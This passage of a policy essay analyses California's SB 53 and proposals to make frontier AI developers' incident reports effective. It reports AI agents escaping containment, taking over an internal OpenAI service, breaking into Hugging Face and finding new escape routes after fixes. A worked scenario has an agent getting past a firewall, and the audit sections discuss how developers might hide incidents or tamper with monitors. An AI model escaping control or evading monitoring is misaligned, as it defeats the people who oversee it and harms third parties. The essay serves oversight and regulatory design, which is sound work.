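The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September of breaking SB 53 in another way. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and give it a tier from one to three for each.

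OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the accompanying reports contained these tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no category for loss of control.

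OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements.

The Midas Project seems to have a good case on the facts, since anyone can check whether the published reports contain the tiers, but the legal question is harder. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it seems to have departed from its framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If it assigned them privately, it should arguably have summarised them in the published reports. Its best defence may be that the assessments under the older policy served the same purpose, but that is hard to argue for loss of control if the older policy doesn't cover it.

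At the maximum penalty, three violations would cost OpenAI $3 million.

### Where the six steps failed

Detection, recognition and correction failed inside companies, while the later failures also involved the law and its overseers.

| Step | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Detection | OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening; Anthropic found its three cases only by searching old logs |
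| Recognition | OpenAI staff saw signs of the escape in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but did not treat them as a loss of control |
| Reporting | SB 53 did not clearly require a report on Hugging Face; Australia heard about Medicare months late; OpenAI published no risk tiers |
| Reading | Unknown, because Snow did not say whether any report had arrived |
| Action | The Office of Emergency Services could ask for cooperation but not compel it; the Attorney General sued four months after the attack |
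| Correction | OpenAI closed one escape route on July 5 and 6, and agents found another within two days |

The Medicare breach may belong under detection as well, depending on when OpenAI found it.

The most damaging failures in the Hugging Face case occurred when people saw the evidence but did not understand how serious it was, as with the rust-red deposits at Davis-Besse. A stricter deadline for reporting to the state would not have changed this, because staff who consider an event routine have no reason to think the deadline applies.

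OpenAI has since changed its own rules. When its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, responders confirmed that the activity was real and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to pause it, but only if someone had classed a network scan as severe enough. OpenAI also shut down the model mainly responsible for the attack and paused some of its training. No overseer in California is responsible for checking whether the new rules work.

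### Why OpenAI asked for a wider law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that circumvent a developer's internal security.

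The immediate reason was that the Hugging Face attack had not triggered SB 53. OpenAI also favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that eventually become a national standard. It would probably find one standard easier to follow than several, and Congress had not passed its own law.

Competition may have been another reason. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. For OpenAI, that scrutiny included hearings, a subpoena and eventually a lawsuit. Rivals with similar incidents could avoid it by saying nothing, but a legal duty would make them disclose too. OpenAI's complaint in November that California was singling it out fits this explanation, although the company did not cite competition as a reason in August.

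Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. OpenAI had opposed California's first attempt at an AI safety law in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after the Governor had signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, noted this history but welcomed the request, because many policymakers still did not realise that a model could be dangerous before its release.

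OpenAI's definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, and also the Medicare breach if the agent got past the portal's security and reached confidential data. It is less clear whether it would have covered the agents' takeover of a service inside OpenAI's own network, which began on June 26 and which staff discovered on July 5. The state would have had to argue that agents capable of that takeover "could" also break into another company, as they did on July 11.

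## How could a regulator make AI developers' safety reports effective?

In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a plan to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. CalMatters reports that the plan would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, license the auditors who test AI models, and let officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The proposals will not be binding unless the Legislature passes them.

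Governor Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the plan (CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026)). He intends to issue an order the following week so that agencies can start preparing. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" and independent verification into law. Lawmakers first meet on December 7, then go into recess until January 4, the day Becerra takes office (KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026)).

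The podcast host Rob Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that a law passed in the ordinary 2027 session would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote. A law from a special session needs only a simple majority, but by Wiblin's account it would take effect about three months after the session ends.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two related laws that Newsom has already signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that test AI systems and safety claims. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. The November plan would require continuous outside oversight of large frontier developers.

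### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Most of SB 53's triggers for reporting require harm, but a developer may see a dangerous event and never learn what harm followed. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but cannot see what they do with the copy.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and applied them to ten documented incidents. Three of the criteria would also suit a national or state regulator:

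- **An "always notify" list.** Countries must report any case of smallpox to the World Health Organization, however few people are ill. The AI list would cover help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights, and loss of the developer's control.
- **A near-miss test.** A narrowly averted incident counts if it reveals a fault that other systems may share.
- **Grouping.** Incidents with the same root cause count together, so 50 small ones can add up to a serious one. EU rules already require this of banks when their computer systems fail.

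The criteria still excluded an alleged plot to use ricin and a case in which nobody escalated a credible warning. These exclusions may be acceptable for an international body, but a regulator that depends on self-reports should want to hear about ignored warnings.

Wiblin says California's plan would require developers to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably many of the 80 or so events that OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General. But the law would also need a rule for counting incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an open problem. The rule could let a developer file one report for each root cause and state how many events it covers.

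Some researchers would go further and require reports of every incident and near miss, however minor. Sidhu and colleagues note that this could strain both companies and authorities, particularly if officials had to read every report themselves. A regulator could avoid most of that burden by requiring prompt reports only for events on the list. Developers would log the rest internally and send the regulator a count each quarter.

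Quarterly counts would also help with harms that have no clear beginning. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but no single conversation would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that developers report when the rate of such a harm changes abnormally, much as banks watch for a jump in fraud losses. The same rule could apply to containment alarms. A developer whose agents usually set off 20 alarms a month would report a month with 60, even if it stopped every agent.

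A broad reporting trigger could also discourage testing. If every alarming result leads to a report, developers have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. California's plan would partly address this by putting the burden of proof on developers, since a developer that had not tested its model could not show that it met the state's standards. This works only for hazards that the standards name. The main safeguard against hazards nobody has thought of yet is still developers' own curiosity, so a regulator should be slow to punish developers for what they find.

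### Deadlines and when they start

The 48-hour limit would be the shortest general deadline in any of the state laws. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) is one of several works that instead tie the deadline to the incident's severity. It proposes deadlines ranging from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest.

A short deadline can produce thin or mistaken reports, and it takes up engineers' time while they are still containing the problem. Staged reporting avoids most of these problems. Sidhu and colleagues describe the European Commission's template for serious incidents, in which a developer first reports only what went wrong and the likely cause, then gives the root cause in a final report. The law should also let a developer correct an honest mistake in the first report without a penalty.

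When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20 and announced this on July 21, so a 48-hour limit starting on July 20 would not have produced an earlier report. But its responders had found on July 5 that agents had taken control of a software service. If the 48 hours had started then, a report would have been due to the state by July 7, four days before the break-in began. The rule would have to list such a takeover as a trigger, because staff did not see it as a loss of control.

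### Triage and a duty to reply

*Triage* means sorting incoming reports by urgency and deciding who must act on each. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence, in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices but checks their claims. The evidence is of little use for checking those claims if no one reviews it.

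Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the law sets no deadline for the review and does not require an answer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) gives the law a low rating for governance because it creates no dedicated regulator. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is also no standard way to grade AI incidents, so two officials might rank the same report differently.

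A regulator could have a named duty officer read each report within one working day and decide whether to act on it, warn others about it, or file it, three outcomes adapted from Gomez and colleagues. The officer would tell the developer the decision and the reason for it. If the officer missed the deadline, the case would pass automatically to a superior. This rule would have kept NHTSA's monitoring of the Chevrolet Cobalt from lapsing when one employee left.

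The obvious worry is the cost of staff to handle the reports. As an invented example, suppose 12 developers each send 50 reports a year, every report takes two hours to read, and one in ten needs a week of follow-up. The regulator would need 1,200 hours for reading and 2,400 for follow-up, or about two full-time employees. If a looser reporting trigger brought in ten times as many similar reports, it would need 20. A state could afford two specialists but might struggle to find 20 at any salary.

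Officials could also meet a duty to reply by sending form letters. This would be harder if the regulator published how many reports it had passed on, how many had led to a repair, and how many replies were late. Formal arrangements for passing incident information between institutions are among the criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*.

### Access to the internal register

The regulator's duty officer sees only what the developer sends. To find out what the developer left out, the regulator needs access to the developer's own records, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to records at nuclear plants.

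Some of these records already exist. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI lab where staff report incidents through an internal chat platform and decide how thoroughly to investigate each one. Monitoring software sends moderately severe alerts to the safety and security teams. The lab also has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its own rules. This is a reasonable way to respond to incidents, but a chat thread is hard to audit. A law could require a numbered register with a date, grade, responsible person and outcome for each entry.

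Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because an entry in the register might explain how to get past a safeguard that millions of people rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and splitting the most sensitive material among different people. Companies already use similar "clean rooms" when they show confidential documents to a possible buyer. A regulator could read the register in the same way and take away only its own conclusions.

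Brundage and colleagues propose that if a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may when a client withholds documents. The developer could take the dispute to arbitration.

Access to internal records may also make staff more careful about what they write. The NRC's approach seems the best available. Under it, a developer would not be fined for a minor problem that it records and fixes, but could be fined for leaving one out.

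### Back-checks and the four levels of audit

Even a complete register contains only the developer's account of its tests, and a back-check can show whether that account is right. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers removed independent audits from SB 53 in response to opposition. The audits were due to start in 2030. The November plan would bring them back in a stronger form.

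Audits differ greatly in what they can find. Brundage and colleagues define four levels:

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Anything the company conceals; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
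| 2. Moderate | Months; sampled logs, past incidents, staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Problems in records the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Years; any system, process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors | Several million dollars a year |
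| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they considered only the first level immediately achievable. They expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026, and thought the third and fourth might be possible in early and late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

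Checking self-reports requires at least the second level, because an auditor at the first level mostly takes the company's word. A large developer under SB 53 has revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost it less than 0.2% of revenue. Cost is therefore a weak objection to auditing these companies, although the estimates are very uncertain. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain from compulsory audits.

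Auditors' independence is a bigger problem. Rif Saurous, who works at the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reported. The November plan would let the state revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or lacked expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. This resembles the most successful reform in the Gujarat experiment, but assignment was only one of four changes there. The plan would also need to stop auditors' pay from depending on the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be paid from another source at the third level and above, and urge research into alternatives to developer payment for all audits.

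One proposal in the plan could discourage thorough audits. It would fund CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, so a developer that chose a more expensive audit would also pay a larger surcharge.

Assigning auditors does not remove every conflict of interest, because the people involved often change jobs. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI. An auditor may be lenient toward a company that could hire her next year, even if that company did not choose her for the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods between such jobs, but acknowledge that long ones could leave too few qualified people. As a compromise, they would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical work but not lead an audit. Wiblin also thinks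 there are too few evaluators to examine every lab in depth.

Under the plan, auditors would send the state their unredacted findings, whereas in Illinois a developer may redact even the copy that officials ask to see.

### How many records an auditor has to read

An auditor doesn't need to read the whole register to catch widespread underreporting. Suppose a developer keeps 400 internal incident records and has wrongly left 20 of them unreported. An auditor picks 45 at random. The chance that the first is not one of the 20 is 380/400. If it is not, the chance that the second is not either is 379/399, and so on. The chance that she misses all 20 is

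(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (336/356) ≈ 0.086

So she finds at least one about 91% of the time, or roughly nine times in ten, after reading only 11% of the records.

This assumes that she recognises an unreported incident when she reads about it. If only ten of the 20 are clear enough for her to recognise, her chance of finding one falls to 70%. Her chance also falls when the developer hides less, to about 45% with five unreported records and 11% with one. Random sampling can therefore expose a habit of not reporting, but it will probably miss a single deliberately hidden result. To find such a result, she should read every record that the developer graded as serious and sample the rest. A developer that wanted to hide a serious result would then also have to grade it falsely.

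The calculation fails if staff never made the records. The register then has 380 entries, all handled properly, and she will find nothing wrong even if she reads every one. Her clean result would also make the developer look more trustworthy than it is.

To find missing records, a regulator has to start from evidence that the developer's staff did not write, such as alerts from monitoring software, network logs or records of computer use. The regulator can then check whether each serious alert has an entry in the register. Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs for this reason, along with *compute accounting*, which compares a company's total computing power with the work it has disclosed.

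Raw logs are much larger than a register, though. Suppose monitors raised 10,000 alerts in a year, and 20 of them were incidents that nobody recorded. If the auditor read 45 alerts at random, she would have only a 9% chance of finding one of the 20. For a 90% chance, she would need to read about 1,090, again roughly 11% of the total. Software could do some of the sorting, but someone outside the company would have to check that it did not discard important alerts. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring monitoring software to open a register entry automatically for every severe alert.

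### Sworn certification by an executive

American financial law requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' periodic reports, and a knowingly false certification is a crime. An AI law could likewise require a named executive to swear each quarter that the register was complete and that the company had reported every incident on the list.

An executive can swear to a false report in good faith if nobody has told her what is wrong. Michael Teal approved the 737 MAX's redesigned software without knowing that a test pilot had struggled with it. Letting executives certify a report "to the best of my knowledge" could even encourage them to avoid bad news. Signatures also didn't prevent false training reports in the US Army.

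The regulator should make the executive who signs a safety report swear to what she did to check it. The certificate could list the teams she asked, the records her staff compared, and any employee who disagreed. An investigator could check each of these later, and an executive who had not asked the team that ran the tests would have broken the law even if she knew of nothing wrong. To keep the signature meaningful, the regulator should require it only for the quarterly statement and the final reports on serious incidents.

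Auditors could sign too. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improved when the lead auditor had to sign the findings.

### Credit, penalties and shutdown orders

The less likely an audit is to find a hidden record, the larger the penalty has to be. If reporting a record would cost a developer $10 million in delays and lost business, and an auditor has an 11% chance of finding it if hidden, the developer must expect to lose about $89 million if caught for the penalty to deter hiding it. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is far too low. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be high enough for a company with turnover above about $3 billion, if the regulator were willing to impose it.

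Credit for reporting an incident should reduce the penalty for the incident but not for concealing it. A developer that reported a contained failure on time would pay nothing, while one that hid the same failure would face the full penalty. The threat of that penalty could lead developers to report every trivial event to be safe, as banks do with suspicious transactions. The list of triggers limits that risk, and so would a rule that reserves the largest penalties for incidents the developer's own staff had graded as serious. But that rule would also give developers a reason to grade incidents as less serious, so auditors would have to check the grading.

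The plan's other sanctions may worry developers more than fines do. Wiblin explains that if a company could not prove it was following the rules, a court could bar it from any further model development until it did. A halt to development could easily cost a leading company more than $89 million.

The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would apply at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened. Each developer would need a shutdown plan, and an independent evaluator would have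 to check it, including how it dealt with a model that resisted shutdown or copied itself elsewhere.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics of the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed called compulsory shutdown technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source models. They were right about models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot recall the copies. Shutdown is much more practical for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, though agents may have left programs running on other people's machines. Wiblin also expects companies to argue in court that the power to compel shutdown denies them due process.

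A shutdown power could discourage the most important reports, since a developer that reports an imminent danger might lose its main product. The plan reduces this risk by limiting the power to cases where the developer is not already acting. A developer that reported the danger and voluntarily shut down the model would not face a shutdown order, although it would still bear the cost of stopping.

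### What to publish

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publish a shorter or redacted version. They also suggest a public website that shows each company's safety policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions.

Publishing incident reports early could help attackers and embarrass companies that reported honestly. Keeping them completely secret would also be harmful, because other developers might not know to look for similar incidents. Anthropic searched its own logs and found three break-ins only because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack. The regulator could address both concerns by sending other developers a confidential warning within days, without naming the company that reported the incident, and publishing a summary once that company had fixed the fault. The summary should describe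 the regulator's response as well as the incident, so that outsiders can also criticise the regulator if it was slow.

SB 53 already directs officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before they pass a report to other parts of government (text at Counsel Stack). A regulator that held unredacted findings from every frontier developer would be an attractive target for hackers. To reduce that risk, it could ask auditors to describe each weakness fully but leave the working attack code at the developer's offices.

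### Protected channels for staff

If nobody made a record, an employee may be the only person who can tell the regulator that it is missing. The November plan would extend California's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. Brundage and colleagues also propose rewards, including bounties for exposing undisclosed computing at the highest audit level. The law should also protect staff who go directly to the Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 does not do.

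Companies may object that a mistaken or resentful employee could expose trade secrets or start an expensive investigation. These risks are smaller if the employee reports only to the regulator. An official with access to the register could look up the incident within a day, and would often find that the company had already dealt with it. If the register had no entry for the incident, the official would have good reason to ask for the logs.

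### One test finding, from the record to the decision

Suppose all these measures are law by March 2028. A developer is testing an unreleased model when an agent tries to send data out of its isolated environment. The firewall blocks the attempt, and nobody is hurt. SB 53 in its present form would probably not require the developer to report the incident.

| Date | Who is responsible | What happens |
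|---|---|---|
| March 6, morning | Test engineer | The monitor opens a register entry automatically. The engineer describes the attempt and pauses the test. |
| March 6, afternoon | Developer's incident manager | She grades it as a contained attempt to escape, which is on the "always notify" list. The 48 hours begin. |
| March 8 | Developer's chief safety officer | He files a one-page report that gives the cause as unknown. |
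| March 9 | Regulator's duty officer | She grades it as urgent, because another developer reported a similar attempt in February. She replies with questions, tells the developer to keep the logs, and assigns a case officer. |
| March 10 | Case officer | He warns other developers without naming this one, and agrees that testing may continue on machines with no network connection. |
| March 13–17 | Evaluator assigned by the state | She repeats the test at the developer's office. The agent gets past the firewall in 3 of 20 runs. |
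| March 22 | Developer's chief safety officer | He signs the final report, which blames a faulty network setting and describes the repair. |
| March 24 | Evaluator | She sends her findings to the regulator unredacted. |
| March 28 | Regulator's director | He orders the developer to keep the model offline until the repair passes an independent test, and imposes no penalty. |
| April 11 | Evaluator | The agent fails to escape in 100 runs. The director lifts the order the same day. |
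| June 30 | Case officer | He publishes a summary of the incident and the regulator's response. |

The 100 clean runs are good evidence but not proof. If the agent still had a 1% chance of escaping on each run, about 37% of 100-run tests would show no escapes (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The director might therefore lift the order on condition that the monitor stayed on.

If this developer reports honestly, it loses about five weeks of normal testing, even without a fine. If a competitor were close to releasing a similar model, the incident manager might feel pressure to grade the attempt as a routine network error. The entry would then stay in a register of 400, and a random sample of 45 would have an 11% chance of including it. The automatic alert makes detection more likely, because an auditor could compare the alert's severity with the manager's grade. The engineer could also contact the regulator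 herself.

The regulator could fail too. If the duty officer had not replied by the end of March 9, the case would have gone to her superior, and the delay would have appeared in the annual figures. She also needed to know about the February report, so the regulator must keep its reports where staff can search them.

The emergency shutdown proposal would probably not give the director the power to issue his March 28 order, because a contained escape attempt in a test is not an imminent catastrophe and the developer had already acted. Lawmakers would also have to give the regulator a lesser power to set conditions on testing and require repairs. Otherwise, the director could only ask the developer to keep its model offline.
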